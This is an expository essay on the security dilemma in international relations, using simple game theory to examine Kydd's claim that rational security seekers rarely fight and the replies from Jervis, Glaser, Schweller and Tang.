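# Do rational security seekers ever fight each other?

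## The security dilemma and the simplest game that captures it

A security dilemma arises when the steps one actor takes to be safer make others less safe. The actors are usually states and the steps are usually military, such as enlarging an army, building a fleet or securing a strip of friendly territory beyond the border. Neighbours cannot be sure that a larger army is only for defence, so they arm too. Both sides may end up poorer and in more danger, although neither wanted anything the other had. Since the early 1950s, scholars of international relations have used the idea to explain arms races and wars that nobody seems to have wanted, most often the First World War.

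Scholars still dispute how well this explanation holds when the actors are rational. The political scientist Andrew Kydd argued that actors who want only to be safe can recognise and reassure one another, so most conflicts imply that someone is greedy or biased. Critics, chiefly Robert Jervis, Evan Montgomery and Shiping Tang, think this removes the tragedy from the security dilemma.

The term "security dilemma" comes from Herz (1950), *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*. Herz began with groups that live side by side with no higher authority over them, a condition the field calls anarchy (which here doesn't imply disorder). Each group has to worry about attack, so it gathers power to escape the power of others. The others then feel less secure and prepare for the worst, which starts what Herz called a "vicious circle of security and power accumulation".

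In the same year, the historian Herbert Butterfield came to a similar idea by studying past wars. In *The Tragic Element in Modern International Conflict*, Butterfield (1950) wrote that people see only the enemy's sins while the fighting lasts, but that long afterwards the historian often finds two parties who were each half right, and behind them a "terrible predicament" that set them at cross-purposes. He assumed an ordinary amount of greed and wilfulness on all sides, however, and granted that these conflicts could hardly have happened among perfect saints. He did not ask the sharper question of whether they could happen among actors who want only safety.

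Booth and Wheeler's *Rethinking the Security Dilemma* (2008) argues that the concept's two founders, Herz and Butterfield, explained the dilemma differently. Herz thought that fear creates a structure of conflict between groups, while Butterfield thought that people cannot grasp that their own peaceful motives might look threatening to others. According to *'To put oneself into the other fellow's place'*, an article on Herz's thought, Butterfield also saw no prospect that leaders would overcome their mutual suspicion, whereas Herz believed that adversaries could come to see each other's apparent hostility differently. Kydd's dispute with his critics largely restates this old disagreement in mathematical form.

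Jervis (1978), *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, gives the standard illustration of the dilemma. A householder can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbours, but states have few ways to protect themselves that don't threaten others. Britain needed a navy strong enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and any such navy could also raid coasts, cut off trade and isolate colonies. When Germany built a powerful fleet before the First World War, the foreign secretary, Edward Grey, told King Edward VII that German superiority at sea would let the German army conquer Britain, while no British naval victory could bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis calls the British position half correct. The German navy was an anti-British instrument, but the British often forgot that their own fleet threatened German colonies and trade in every quarrel.

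### Spirals, deterrence and the claim that Kydd attacked

In a spiral, each side's defensive steps frighten the other into taking more of its own. In his 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*, Jervis contrasted this account of how conflicts start with a rival one, deterrence. Stephen Van Evera compares the two in a teaching handout on MIT OpenCourseWare. In both, a state adopts a policy that leads to war because it wrongly expects the policy to make the other side comply. In the spiral model, the state mistakes a frightened rival for a hostile one, and its threats frighten the rival more. In the deterrence model, the rival really is hostile, and the state's concessions persuade it that nobody will resist.

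The two models therefore recommend opposite policies, and a government has to choose before it knows which one applies. Wrongly suspecting another state creates an enmity that neither side intended, while wrongly trusting it leaves the government's own state open to coercion. Booth and Wheeler give the example of Britain in the mid-1930s, when it was unsure what the new Nazi regime wanted. Confronting Germany might inflame a nationalism that the Versailles treaty had already stoked, but accepting German rearmament might let Germany get ahead in an arms race.

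Some spirals involve no mistake. Van Evera's *Three Types of Spirals* separates spirals that are blunders from those that are tragedies. Some blundering states overestimate how readily others give in to threats, and others fail to see which of the other side's interests they are harming. In a tragic spiral, a state knows that its measures threaten its neighbour and will probably provoke a response, but it sees no other way to be safe. Van Evera thinks misperception is so central to the spiral model that he would rather call the tragic kind "security dilemma" conflicts. The tragic kind is the relevant one here, since a rational actor should not blunder systematically.

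Kenneth Waltz and John Mearsheimer, the best-known structural realists (theorists who explain what states do mainly by their situation under anarchy), claimed that the wish for safety is enough by itself to produce conflict. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024), in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, quote Waltz as writing that a state of war exists under anarchy if all parties lust for power, and also if they "seek only to ensure their own safety". Mearsheimer's premises, as they report them, include that states can never be certain of one another's intentions, that survival is the primary goal of great powers, and that great powers are rational. From such premises he derives fear, self-help and the pursuit of as much power as possible, though Acemoglu and Wolitzky qualify this derivation with the word "supposedly".

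Rosato (2026), in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, defends the claim that great powers always face the security dilemma and that it almost always makes them compete for the means to security. Charles Glaser and other defensive realists had long objected. According to the summary in *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma* (Acharya and Ramsay 2013), they think two states that seek security should not find it hard to cooperate once each recognises that the other seeks security too. Uncertainty about motives complicates matters, in their view, but does not normally lead to conflict.

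Mearsheimer's argument depends heavily on the step from "states can never be certain" to "states must compete". A little game theory is enough to examine that step.

### The one-shot game

Game theorists call what an actor wants its type. Each actor knows its own type but can only estimate the other's. Two types are enough here. A security seeker prefers mutual restraint to exploiting the other's restraint, while a greedy actor prefers to exploit it even when its own security is not at risk. (Other writers call the security seeker "normal", "benign" or "trustworthy", and the greedy actor "bad", "hostile" or "expansionist".) An actor's trust is the probability it assigns to the other being a security seeker, and its mistrust is one minus that probability. A conflict is tragic when both sides are in fact security seekers.

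Rational here means only that actors choose by weighing the consequences of their options. In his game theory textbook, *International Relations Theory*, Kydd calls the assumption that states are rational "clearly false, as a descriptive matter", though perhaps close enough to the truth in some contexts. The assumption is still useful, because if tragic conflict can occur between rational actors, better reasoning will not eliminate it.

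Two actors each choose once, at the same time, between restraint and aggression. The numbers are payoffs to the actor named in the left-hand column, and only their relative size matters.

| | Other shows restraint | Other is aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Security seeker shows restraint | 2 | −1 |
| Security seeker is aggressive | 1 | 0 |
| Greedy actor shows restraint | 1 | −1 |
| Greedy actor is aggressive | 2 | 0 |

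The security seeker's payoffs are those of the Stag Hunt, which Jervis took from Rousseau. If all the hunters hold their positions, they catch a stag, the outcome each of them likes best. A hunter who chases a rabbit gets a smaller meal and ruins the hunt for those who stayed. The only reason to chase the rabbit is fear that another hunter will. The greedy actor's payoffs are those of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which aggression is better whatever the other side does. Aggression yields 2 rather than 1 against restraint, and 0 rather than −1 against aggression.

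Governments sometimes reason this way. Jervis reprints a British army memorandum of 1903 on rival railway plans near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. If Britain built and Russia did not, Britain would gain a defensive advantage. If Russia alone built, Russia would gain an offensive one. If both built, the advantages would cancel out and Britain would merely have spent the money. The memorandum concludes that Britain should build. As Jervis points out, it never mentions the possibility that neither side would build, the outcome that might have had the payoff of 2.

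Suppose a security seeker has trust t in its opponent, and expects a security seeker to show restraint and a greedy actor to attack. Restraint then yields 2 with probability t and −1 with probability 1 − t, for an expected payoff of 3t − 1. Aggression yields 1 with probability t and 0 otherwise, for an expected payoff of t. Restraint is at least as good when 3t − 1 ≥ t, or t ≥ 1/2. A security seeker who thinks its opponent is more likely than not to be greedy will therefore attack, which is rational given its beliefs.

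If both sides have trust of at least one half, mutual restraint between security seekers is an equilibrium. In an equilibrium, no actor could do better by changing only its own choice, given its beliefs and what it expects the others to do. Mutual aggression is also an equilibrium, at every level of trust. If either side's trust is below one half, security seekers on both sides will attack. Acemoglu and Wolitzky stress how demanding it is to require trust on both sides. Suppose everyone knows the first actor is a security seeker, but its own trust in the second is below one half. The first will attack out of doubt. The second can foresee this and will attack too, even though it knows the first is a security seeker.

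The threshold of one half belongs to these particular payoffs. For the general rule, Acemoglu and Wolitzky set the value of peace at 1 and of mutual conflict at 0. They write g for the payoff from striking first at an opponent who shows restraint, and l for the loss when the opponent strikes first. With mistrust m, restraint pays (1 − m) − ml and aggression pays (1 − m)g. Restraint is worthwhile when (1 − m)(1 − g) is at least ml, so mistrust may not exceed

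(1 − g) / (1 − g + l).

Halving the payoffs in the table gives g = ½ and l = ½, and the formula gives the threshold of one half. A larger g or l lowers the level of mistrust at which peace is still possible. If g stays at ½ but l rises to 4, so that suffering a surprise attack is catastrophic, the threshold falls to one ninth, and a security seeker needs to be about 89 per cent sure of the other. If g is 0 and l is ¼, as might happen behind good fortifications, being 20 per cent sure is enough.

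Jervis had made the same point in prose. He thought the fear of exploitation drives the security dilemma more strongly than anything else, and he compared Britain and Austria after the Napoleonic Wars. Britain, an island with stable politics, could wait until an aggressor had shown its intentions and then stop it. Austria had strong powers all around it and would have been in grave danger if it had waited that long. So Austria claimed a right to intervene in its neighbours' internal affairs, and Britain rejected the doctrine. A difference in l could explain this disagreement even if neither government was greedier or more suspicious than the other.

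The step from uncertainty to competition looks weak here. Booth and Wheeler quote Barry Posen's advice that states "must assume the worst because the worst is possible". In the game, that means acting as if trust were zero whenever it is below one. A rational security seeker instead compares its trust with a threshold, which may be 20 per cent or 89 per cent but is always below 100 per cent if the loss from a first strike is finite. Mearsheimer is right that states can never be certain, but his conclusion also requires that, in most cases that matter, trust is low or the loss from exploitation is very large. His defenders can answer that the loss is very large for great powers because it may include conquest. The formula gives this answer some support, since a larger loss raises the threshold.

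The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of how common tragic conflict would be. Suppose that actors meet at random, that trust matches the true share of security seekers, and that security seekers show restraint whenever trust allows it. With the threshold at one half, two security seekers fight only if fewer than half of all actors are security seekers. Everyone then fights everyone, and the share of fights between two security seekers is t squared, which is less than a quarter. Most conflicts would involve a greedy actor, much as Kydd thinks. With l at 4, however, everyone fights whenever trust is below eight ninths, and up to 79 per cent of fights can be tragic. The share of tragic fights in this model therefore depends on how much an actor loses by being wrong.

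It also depends on trust being accurate. Acemoglu and Wolitzky note that who attacks does not depend on whether the probability is the true one or merely what the other side believes, for whatever reason. The difference does matter for counting tragedies, because a population made up entirely of security seekers who wrongly put trust at 40 per cent would fight constantly, and every fight would be tragic.

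In models like this one, "conflict" is an abstract hostile choice that may stand for arming, a crisis or war. When Jervis labels the outcomes of his Stag Hunt, defection is keeping a high level of arms, and mutual defection is an arms competition with a high risk of war. The values of g and l depend on which reading is used. Missing a year of an arms race may do little harm, while losing an air force on the ground in the first hour of a war may be disastrous. A proof that security seekers can end up in "conflict" may therefore show only that they sometimes buy weapons they would rather not have bought, and a historical case in which they avoided war does not show that they avoided the security dilemma.

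### Three questions under one title

The question of whether rational security seekers ever fight each other combines three questions, which differ in what the actors know and what they can do about it.

Suppose two security seekers know each other's type. Trust is then 1, and a security seeker that expects restraint gets 2 from restraint and 1 from aggression, so it has no reason to attack. They could still fight if each expected the other to attack although neither wanted to, or if doubt remained about what each side knows of the other's beliefs. In Acharya and Ramsay's model, each side is certain that the other is trustworthy, and certain that the other is certain, yet cooperation fails because there is doubt at some higher level of beliefs about beliefs. (The underlying uncertainty is about whether military technology favours attack, which determines whether a state would reciprocate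 restraint.) Types may also change over time. Jervis observed that decision makers who support the status quo cannot bind their successors to it, whereas the simple game fixes each actor's type permanently.

When actors don't know each other's types and have only their prior beliefs to go on, rational security seekers will fight if trust on either side is below the threshold. Everyone in the debate can accept this, since it follows from the payoffs. They disagree about how often trust is that low and why it would stay low.

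In the third version, an actor can try to raise the other side's trust before the decisive moment, which is called reassurance. The other side then updates its belief by Bayes' rule. Suppose 40 of 100 possible opponents are security seekers, so trust is 40 per cent, which is too low for peace in the table above. Suppose also that nine in ten security seekers would withdraw some troops from the border, and that three in ten greedy actors would do the same as a trick. Withdrawals then come from 36 security seekers and 18 greedy actors. Someone who sees a withdrawal should therefore raise trust from 40 per cent to 36 out of 54, or two thirds, which is enough for restraint.

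The gesture builds more trust when fewer greedy actors would copy it. If greedy actors and security seekers withdraw troops equally often, a withdrawal carries no information and trust doesn't change. If greedy actors would lose too much by copying the withdrawal, it is a costly signal. In the extreme case, called a separating equilibrium, the two types always act differently, so a single act reveals an actor's type. Kydd's reassurance game, which has two rounds instead of one, is designed to show when security seekers can make such a gesture without losing too much.

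Booth and Wheeler report the pessimistic view that however peaceful a state believes itself to be, it can never fully convey this to others. That is surely right, but peace in the game requires only that the signal raise trust above the threshold. The harder objections are that sending the signal may expose a state to attack, so a security seeker would not dare send it when l is large, and that the other side may misread it.

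## Kydd's case that security seekers can recognise one another

Structural realists start from the premise that, in crucial situations, "the ultimate concern of states is not for power but for security" (Waltz 1988, *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory*). From a similar premise, Jervis concluded that anarchy makes states act in ways that leave everyone worse off, even if all of them are content with what they have. On this view, an arms race can start without any state being greedy.

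In *Neorealism's Status-Quo Bias* (1996), the political scientist Randall Schweller objected that if every state wants only to survive, and every state knows this about the others, it is hard to see what any of them fears. He compared the realists' world to one with plenty of police officers and no robbers. Schweller also denied that there is a security dilemma when a greedy state does exist, because the states that arm against it are right to do so. Glaser (1997) notes this view in *The Security Dilemma Revisited* and disagrees with it.

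These two cases leave out a third, in which no state is greedy but no state can be sure of that. A security dilemma is possible here, but the states' fear needs explaining. If all states are security seekers, a state that thinks another has only a 40 per cent chance of being one is badly wrong, and a rational state should not stay so wrong for long. Arena (2009), reviewing Kydd's later book in *Andrew Kydd, Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*, finds it strange that defensive realists take all states to be security seekers and then insist that these states don't trust one another. He thinks they would do better to grant that some states may really be expansionist, because the others would then have good reason to be afraid.

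### What rational observers can learn

Kydd examined this third case in *Sheep in Sheep's Clothing: Why Security Seekers Do Not Fight One Another* (1997). He argues that a state that wants only safety can usually make this plain, and that rational observers will notice.

Kydd argues that a security seeker gains nothing by attacking another security seeker that it expects to show restraint. It attacks only because the other might be greedy or might attack out of fear. That fear also comes from the thought that someone might be greedy, so every layer of fear depends on the possible presence of a greedy actor. Mistrust should therefore shrink as evidence grows that a particular state isn't greedy. Structural realists who reason from permanent uncertainty to permanent competition leave out the possibility of learning this.

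Promises can't show that a state seeks only security, since a greedy state would make them too. Fearon (1995) adds in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that states could commit themselves to using their weapons only for defence if some authority could hold them to it, but under anarchy none can. Observers have to look at conduct instead, especially where security seekers and greedy states would act differently.

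Kydd and other scholars also treat domestic conduct, such as free elections and respect for ethnic minorities and human rights, as a sign of peaceful aims abroad. A government that respects the rights of people it could easily coerce shows that it doesn't take everything its power would allow. The inference is weaker than it may look, because voters can support conquest, and a state may treat its own citizens well and foreigners badly.

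Conduct towards weak neighbours is informative for a similar reason. A great power that leaves a rich and defenceless neighbour alone can't be doing so out of fear of it, so its restraint is fairly good evidence of security seeking. Seizing the neighbour is poorer evidence of greed, because a state may also expand for security. It may occupy part of a buffer zone to protect itself, for example, whereupon its rival occupies the rest. Glaser separates these two reasons for expansion and complains that words such as "aggressive" and "expansionist" blur them. He suggests that a security seeker facing a greedy rival may come to see expansion as useful for its own protection, so that its payoffs become those of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Some of his game-theory colleagues objected that payoffs shouldn't depend on who the opponent is.

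Several signs can together be convincing even if no single one is. Suppose again that a state's trust is 40 per cent, and that security seekers show a certain sign three times as often as greedy states. One such sign raises trust to 67 per cent, a second to 86 per cent and a third to 95 per cent. This arithmetic assumes that the signs are independent of one another. If a government holds an election, frees prisoners and signs a treaty, all to impress the same foreign lender, those acts count as closer to one sign than to three.

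### Why open politics helps

Democracies can more easily show that they are security seekers. A democratic government that wants to expand has to win votes for the money and persuade a large public while foreign diplomats and journalists watch, so it would find it hard to pursue a programme of conquest in secret. Open politics helps security seekers by making a state's motives harder to conceal, though it doesn't turn a greedy state into a security seeker.

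The naval race between Britain and Germany, which Kydd discusses in *Game Theory and the Spiral Model* (1997), shows both the advantage of open politics and its limits. In 1909 Britain's governing Liberal Party fought over how much to spend on the navy, so foreigners could see that many British politicians wanted to spend less. In Germany, Kaiser Wilhelm II had told a reporter from the *Daily Telegraph* in 1907 that the German navy was meant for use against the Japanese. Kydd calls the claim preposterous and thinks it only made relations worse. Yet British openness didn't end German fears. The historian Jonathan Steinberg wrote of a "Copenhagen complex", the fear in Germany that the Royal Navy would destroy the new fleet in harbour in an attack like the one on Copenhagen a century before. Kydd's theory can account for this case only if the German fear was biased, Germany had aims of its own,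 or the British evidence was weaker than it looks in hindsight.

A democracy's openness lets other states judge its motives, but it doesn't help the democracy judge the motives of a closed state. A closed security seeker that fully trusts a democracy will still attack if the democracy trusts it too little, because it can foresee that the democracy will attack. Kydd's point about openness can therefore explain peace between democracies better than peace between a democracy and a secretive security seeker, which needs some other way to show that it only wants security.

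### What follows for structural realism

If rational security seekers can usually recognise one another, the wish for security is not enough to explain war. At least one side must be greedy or have misread the evidence. Kydd's conclusion directly challenges Waltz, as well as Mearsheimer's argument that uncertainty and the wish to survive make states compete.

The claim is more plausible than it sounds. In the one-shot game, most fights already involved a greedy actor when beliefs were accurate and the threshold was one half, so mistrust strong enough to cause a war would usually be deserved. This does not hold when a surprise attack would be catastrophic.

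Rosato (2014), in *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers*, rejects the premise about evidence. He argues that neither states' domestic characteristics nor their behaviour is a reliable guide to their intentions, and that competition will therefore remain the norm. Glaser, Kydd, Mark Haas and John Owen replied to him in a published exchange, *Can Great Powers Discern Intentions?* (2015).

The higher the stakes, the more reliable the evidence must be. A state that starts at 40 per cent trust and has a threshold of 50 per cent needs evidence only one and a half times as likely to come from a security seeker as from a greedy state. Many ordinary facts about a government would meet that standard. If the threshold is 89 per cent, the evidence must be twelve times as likely, and few government actions provide evidence that strong. Rosato's objection therefore has force mainly when a mistake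 could mean conquest. Great powers, his subject, often believe that they face this risk, although nuclear weapons and oceans make the belief less convincing for some of them.

### Domestic policy as a signal to foreigners

A closed state can still reveal something about its intentions by how it treats its own people. Andrei Sakharov, the physicist and dissident, returned from internal exile in 1986, the year after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in the Soviet Union. George Shultz, the American secretary of state, later wrote that Sakharov's release impressed some of Gorbachev's severest sceptics. The Soviet government also let far more people emigrate, loosened censorship and legalised some private enterprise. These changes began before the December 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which Kydd's 2005 book treats as the first important costly signal of Soviet intentions.

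Recent formal work on trust between states explains why a mistrustful government might start with domestic reforms. The rival's next move greatly affects the payoff from cutting an army but has very little effect on the payoff from freeing a dissident. A security seeker can therefore take the domestic step even if it expects no goodwill in return.

The earlier payoffs show how much independence from the rival is needed. With mutual restraint worth 1, and g and l as before, let b be the share of a policy's payoff that doesn't depend on the rival. Now take the worst case, in which the rival is certain to exploit whatever it can. The cooperative policy is then worth b − (1 − b)l, and the uncooperative one is worth bg. The cooperative policy is better when b is greater than

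l / (1 − g + l).

This is the level of trust that the one-shot game requires for restraint. A state with no trust at all can make the gesture if the share of the payoff that doesn't depend on the rival is as high as the trust it would otherwise need. With g and l both at one half, that share must be half. With l raised to 4, it must be about 89 per cent, which rules out most military concessions but perhaps not the release of a prisoner.

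A gesture that security seekers can tolerate making is useful evidence only if greedy states would dislike making it, and some domestic reforms meet that test better than others. Gorbachev expected greater openness to reduce corruption and make the economy more efficient. A greedy Soviet leader who wanted a richer base for the army might have liked that too. Releasing Sakharov or letting critics emigrate did less for Soviet power, so it was probably better evidence of a change in aims. Gorbachev's military concessions in the missile talks also mattered, so it is hard to say how much the reforms alone increased trust.

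Foreign governments may also draw narrower conclusions than "this state is a security seeker". In 1958 Gamal Abdel Nasser cracked down on Egyptian Communists, and American officials who had recently compared him to Hitler began to repair relations with him. A military coup in South Korea in 1961, followed by economic reform from above, restored some of Washington's confidence in that ally. Neither event showed respect for anyone's rights. The Americans apparently learned that these governments would get along with the United States, and a Communist government would have drawn a different conclusion from the same events.

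Arena makes a related criticism of Kydd's models. In two of the three models in the 2005 book, trust is specific to each pair of states, so Britain and the Soviet Union might have held quite different views of the United States and both been right. Arena complains that Kydd nonetheless often writes as if the United States were trustworthy in general, and treats Soviet conduct towards other countries as evidence of how the Soviet Union would treat the Americans. This inference can be reasonable, but it needs the extra assumption that a state that is greedy towards one country is likely to be greedy towards others. Kydd's argument from conduct towards minorities and weak neighbours needs the same assumption.

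### Why a weapons programme frightens rational neighbours

*Game Theory and the Spiral Model*, published in April 1997, some months before *Sheep in Sheep's Clothing*, deals with a less hopeful kind of evidence, military buildups. When a state builds up its forces, others sometimes conclude that it is more aggressive than they had thought. Scholars often attribute this to psychological bias, particularly a failure to see that the state might be arming out of fear. Kydd used a model of an arms race to show that a buildup can raise fear even among rational observers.

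Each state in the model is either greedy or a security seeker, and either trusting or fearful. Neither state knows whether the other is greedy or how fearful it is. Their levels of fear differ because their intelligence is private and fallible. States first decide whether to build weapons and may then attack. After learning from what happened, they get another chance to attack.

Suppose, for illustration, that an observing security seeker sees a 60 per cent chance that another state is also a security seeker, that every greedy state builds arms, and that half of all security seekers do so out of fear. Of 100 possible opponents, 40 greedy states and 30 security seekers will build, so trust in a state that builds falls to 30 out of 70, or 43 per cent. The observer has reasoned correctly, but if it holds back only when trust is at least 50 per cent, a frightened security seeker has made another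 security seeker willing to attack it.

Varying the share of security seekers that an observer believes are frightened shows the effect of bias. An observer who can't imagine that the other side is afraid will assume that no security seeker builds, so a buildup will cut its trust from 60 per cent to zero. This is the extreme case that Jervis described. An observer who is sure that every security seeker would build learns nothing from a buildup, and its trust stays at 60 per cent. Glaser adopted Kydd's point that a spiral doesn't require this bias and can start as soon as the adversary thinks there is *some* chance that the other state feels secure. He also faulted Jervis for not explaining how rational states could spiral. Jervis had written that states often can't infer motives from forces and so tend to assume the worst. Glaser replied that a state which learns nothing has no reason to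 change its estimate.

Observers can't always infer a state's motives from the kind of weapons it buys. Glaser lists several reasons why a pure security seeker might buy offensive forces. Offence may have a great advantage over defence. The state may have distant allies to protect, or may expect to have to retake territory lost early in a war. The threat of a counter-offensive may also deter attack. Observers who see tanks or bombers should therefore lower their trust by less than they would if only greedy states had a use for them.

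A state can also reveal its type by not building arms. In the numerical example, only security seekers refrain, so restraint identifies them at once. Kydd found that weak states, and states that would suffer greatly from arms races and war, are especially likely to refrain in order to signal peaceful aims. A weak state would probably lose an arms race, and a frightened rival could do it great harm. But weakness may also make being exploited more dangerous, as it did for Austria after 1815. Kydd's result is more plausible for a state that lacks money than for one that lacks defensible borders.

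### From "do not fight" to "seldom fight"

The unqualified subtitle of Kydd's 1997 article *Sheep in Sheep's Clothing* is that security seekers do not fight each other. But the model he published a few months earlier already includes a danger of war between them if there is an advantage in striking first. A charitable reading is that the subtitle describes what happens once states have had time to learn, and the model describes what can happen before then. Even so, the subtitle is stronger than the model supports.

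The titles of Kydd's later papers suggest that his emphasis shifted towards trust. In 2000 he published *Trust, Reassurance and Cooperation* and *Overcoming Mistrust*, and in 2001 an article on NATO enlargement with "trust breaking" in its title. In this work security seekers have to act to earn trust, and may fail. In his model of reassurance, a smaller decision comes before a larger one, so they can take a limited risk to show that they are security seekers.

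By 2005, in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*, Kydd no longer flatly denied that rational security seekers could fight each other. He distinguished tragic spirals, in which both states are security seekers, from non-tragic ones, in which at least one is greedy. Both can occur between rational states that have imperfect information about each other, but he concluded that non-tragic spirals are far more likely. He applied the distinction to the origins of the Cold War and sided with the traditional account, in which a security-minded United States faced a Soviet Union that was probably expansionist. Arena credits the book with explaining how tragic spirals can happen without errors in reasoning and why most spirals would not be tragic.

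This concedes a lot to the people Kydd had argued against. If rational security seekers sometimes fight, Jervis and Butterfield were right that tragic conflict is possible, and Kydd was right only that observers shouldn't presume it when they see a conflict. The remaining claim is about how often such conflict happens. It can't be settled with a model alone, because the answer depends on how many states are greedy, how good the evidence about them is and how harmful a mistake would be. Kydd's name for his position, "Bayesian realism", reflects the change. He explains conflict by the level of trust and the quality of information, where realists had explained it by anarchy. Arena thinks the label unnecessary because, on his reading, Kydd had simply repaired defensive realism by letting some states be greedy.

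Glaser always supported Kydd's method more than the claim in his subtitle. He agreed that rational states update their beliefs and that cooperation can be the best way to become secure. He also held that the security dilemma explains how states with compatible goals end up competing and at war, and that its severity varies with military technology. Kydd's 2005 position is closer to Glaser's than his 1997 position was.

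Schweller stays closer to the original objection in *The Logic and Illogic of the Security Dilemma and Contemporary Realism* (2010), where he argues that theorists must add psychology to explain war among pure security seekers. His argument is compatible with Kydd's account of tragic conflict between rational actors because the two start from different assumptions. Schweller assumes that all states are security seekers, so states with accurate beliefs would have no one to fear, and only misperception can start a fight. Kydd assumes that some states are greedy, and a security seeker can be unlucky enough to look like one. There have been enough conquerors in history to make Kydd's assumption the more useful one.

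## Jervis and Tang on tragedy between actors who mean no harm

In Kydd's models, a security seeker sometimes looks greedy through bad luck. Jervis thought luck had little to do with it and argued that states which want only to keep what they have regularly look greedy to one another, partly because of how leaders think about their own weapons and partly because of what states must do to be safe. If he is right, a model that gives every actor good judgement leaves out much of what makes such states quarrel.

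Jervis developed this argument in *Perception and Misperception* (1976) and his 1978 article on cooperation, about twenty years before Kydd's *Sheep in Sheep's Clothing*. He returned to the subject in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?* (2001), after Kydd had published, but there he argues mainly with historians. Anyone who wants his answer to Kydd has to assemble it from these works.

### How peaceful states come to look hostile

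At the 1949 US Senate hearings on the treaty that founded NATO, Secretary of State Dean Acheson testified that the treaty was aimed only at armed aggression. He added that any nation that felt threatened by it should remember the biblical line about the guilty who flee when nobody pursues them. Senator Tom Connally agreed and compared the treaty to a law against burglary, which worries only burglars.

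Jervis uses the exchange to illustrate two connected failures of empathy. A government knows its own arms are for defence and assumes others know it too. It therefore sees no innocent reason for another state to object or to build more arms in reply, and it takes any objection as proof of bad intentions. Jervis thought this was common. In a passage of the 1976 book that appears in study notes on the SAASS Comps Prep Wiki, he wrote that postwar American statesmen could not see their country's huge power, even when used for others' good, as a standing threat to much of the world.

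The earlier arithmetic about arms also applies to protests. If every greedy state would protest at a new alliance, and half of all security seekers would too because the alliance frightens them, a protest should lower a government's trust from 60 per cent to 43. A government that reasons like Acheson thinks innocent states never protest, so a protest lowers its trust to zero.

Whether the mistake changes what the government does depends on how much trust it needs before it will show restraint. In the one-shot game, that threshold was 20 per cent for a government with good fortifications. Such a government would keep the peace if it read the protest correctly but break it if it reasoned like Acheson. If the threshold is 50 per cent, the government will abandon restraint after the protest either way. Such misreadings therefore make the most difference between states that are fairly safe. States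 that a surprise attack could ruin will come into conflict over much less, even if their leaders reason perfectly.

Leaders who overlook how their arms affect other states think the only downside of buying more is the expense. When in doubt, they buy more, and they neglect other ways to become safer, such as addressing the other side's legitimate grievances. Jervis thought that two such states, both content with what they have, would very probably quarrel more than their situation requires and might even go to war. Kydd could accept this, because states can buy weapons they don't need and still remain at peace.

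A misreading does more harm when it becomes a fixed view of the other side's character. Jervis (1976) argued that the security dilemma leaves decision makers with inflexible images of their opponents' intentions and of their own. Suppose the state in the last example protests three times against the same alliance. The same fear, or the same ambition, lies behind all three protests, so the second and third add almost no information and trust should stay near 43 per cent. A leader who treats each protest as new evidence of the state's character will lower trust to 43 per cent, then 27, then 16, even though the state is still acting on the same fear.

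These images can change, though slowly. In 1978 Jervis cited a finding that 36 per cent of American military officers considered Soviet motives mainly defensive. Less than twenty years earlier, officers had disagreed only about whether the Soviet Union wanted to conquer the world or merely to expand. Kydd could count this as learning, but a change that takes nearly two decades is little help in a crisis.

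Leaders can also err towards trust. The British were inclined to think that Hitler wanted only to correct legitimate and limited grievances, partly because of what they believed had caused the First World War. Jervis remarks that their policy was well designed for a Germany content with the status quo, but that it helped destroy Europe.

Even leaders who avoided all these errors could frighten their neighbours, because some ways of becoming safer make others less safe. A country that depends on foreign supplies has to worry about losing them in wartime, which Jervis thinks partly explains Japan's drive into China and Southeast Asia before the Second World War. Whatever a state takes to protect itself then needs protecting too. The British statesman Arthur Balfour complained that every five years or so he found a new sphere that Britain had to guard to protect the gateways of India, and that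 those gateways kept getting further from India.

Geography can have the same effect. Before 1914, Germany was surrounded by powerful states and on bad terms with both France and Russia. Jervis thinks that even a Germany content with its borders would have had little choice but to adopt something like the Schlieffen Plan, which meant defeating one enemy quickly before turning to the other. Some leaders also define safety so broadly that others cannot be safe at the same time. Winston Churchill, as the minister in charge of the British navy, worried that the warships of small countries might one day join Britain's enemies. "It is sport to them," he wrote. "It is death to us." If every state wanted enough ships to beat any possible combination of rivals, most could not get enough.

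In the 2001 essay, Jervis calls the extreme case a "deep" security dilemma. Both sides would give up expansion for safety, but no arrangement can make both feel safe. If each feels safe only when it has the larger army, learning about the other's motives won't help. Jervis quotes a minister of Catherine the Great who thought that "that which stops growing begins to rot". A government that believes this has to expand to feel safe, whatever its neighbours do.

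The deep dilemma is hard to fit into Kydd's two types. A state that needs superiority to feel safe would rather arm while its rival holds back than have both hold back. It has a greedy actor's payoffs, but its motive is fear. Kydd can keep his claim that most conflicts involve someone greedy or biased if he counts such states as greedy, but the word would then no longer mean wanting more than safety. Two governments could both be greedy in this sense and still be the frightened, unambitious parties that Butterfield had in mind.

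Jervis did not oppose rational models. Much of the 1978 article examines how cooperation depends on what states stand to gain or lose, and he asks why, given such a gloomy picture, "are we not all dead?" Part of his answer is that international politics is usually a series of small transactions, in each of which a state can see whether the other has cooperated and loses little if it has not. He thought wars between states content with the status quo would otherwise be much more common. Kydd's reassurance game, in which a small decision comes before a large one, uses much the same idea.

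### What Tang counts as a security dilemma

The political scientist Shiping Tang thinks scholars use the term "security dilemma" too loosely. In *The Security Dilemma: A Conceptual Analysis* (*Security Studies*, 2009), he treats three conditions as essential: the actors live under anarchy, neither has malign intentions towards the other, and they accumulate some power, which inevitably includes some ability to attack.

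In *The security dilemma and ethnic conflict*, Tang (2010) uses this definition to criticise scholars who apply the concept to groups inside a country. Anarchy can exist there too, when the central authority collapses and nobody protects one group from another. Tang regards anarchy as a condition that allows the dilemma to arise, not as its direct cause. His requirement that neither side have malign intentions rules out more cases. Stuart Kaufman, who studies ethnic wars, wrote that people don't engage in ethnic violence unless they actively want to harm each other. Tang replies that people who want this evidently have malign intentions, so what Kaufman describes is not a security dilemma.

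Tang calls states without malign intentions "benign", and he thinks the usual contrast between security-seeking and power-seeking states is misleading. He argues that all states want power, but only malign ones pursue it by intentionally threatening others. By this test, a state that conquers a neighbour out of fear for its own security is malign. Tang thinks that anyone who accepts the idea of "defensive expansion" has abandoned the distinction between malign and benign states.

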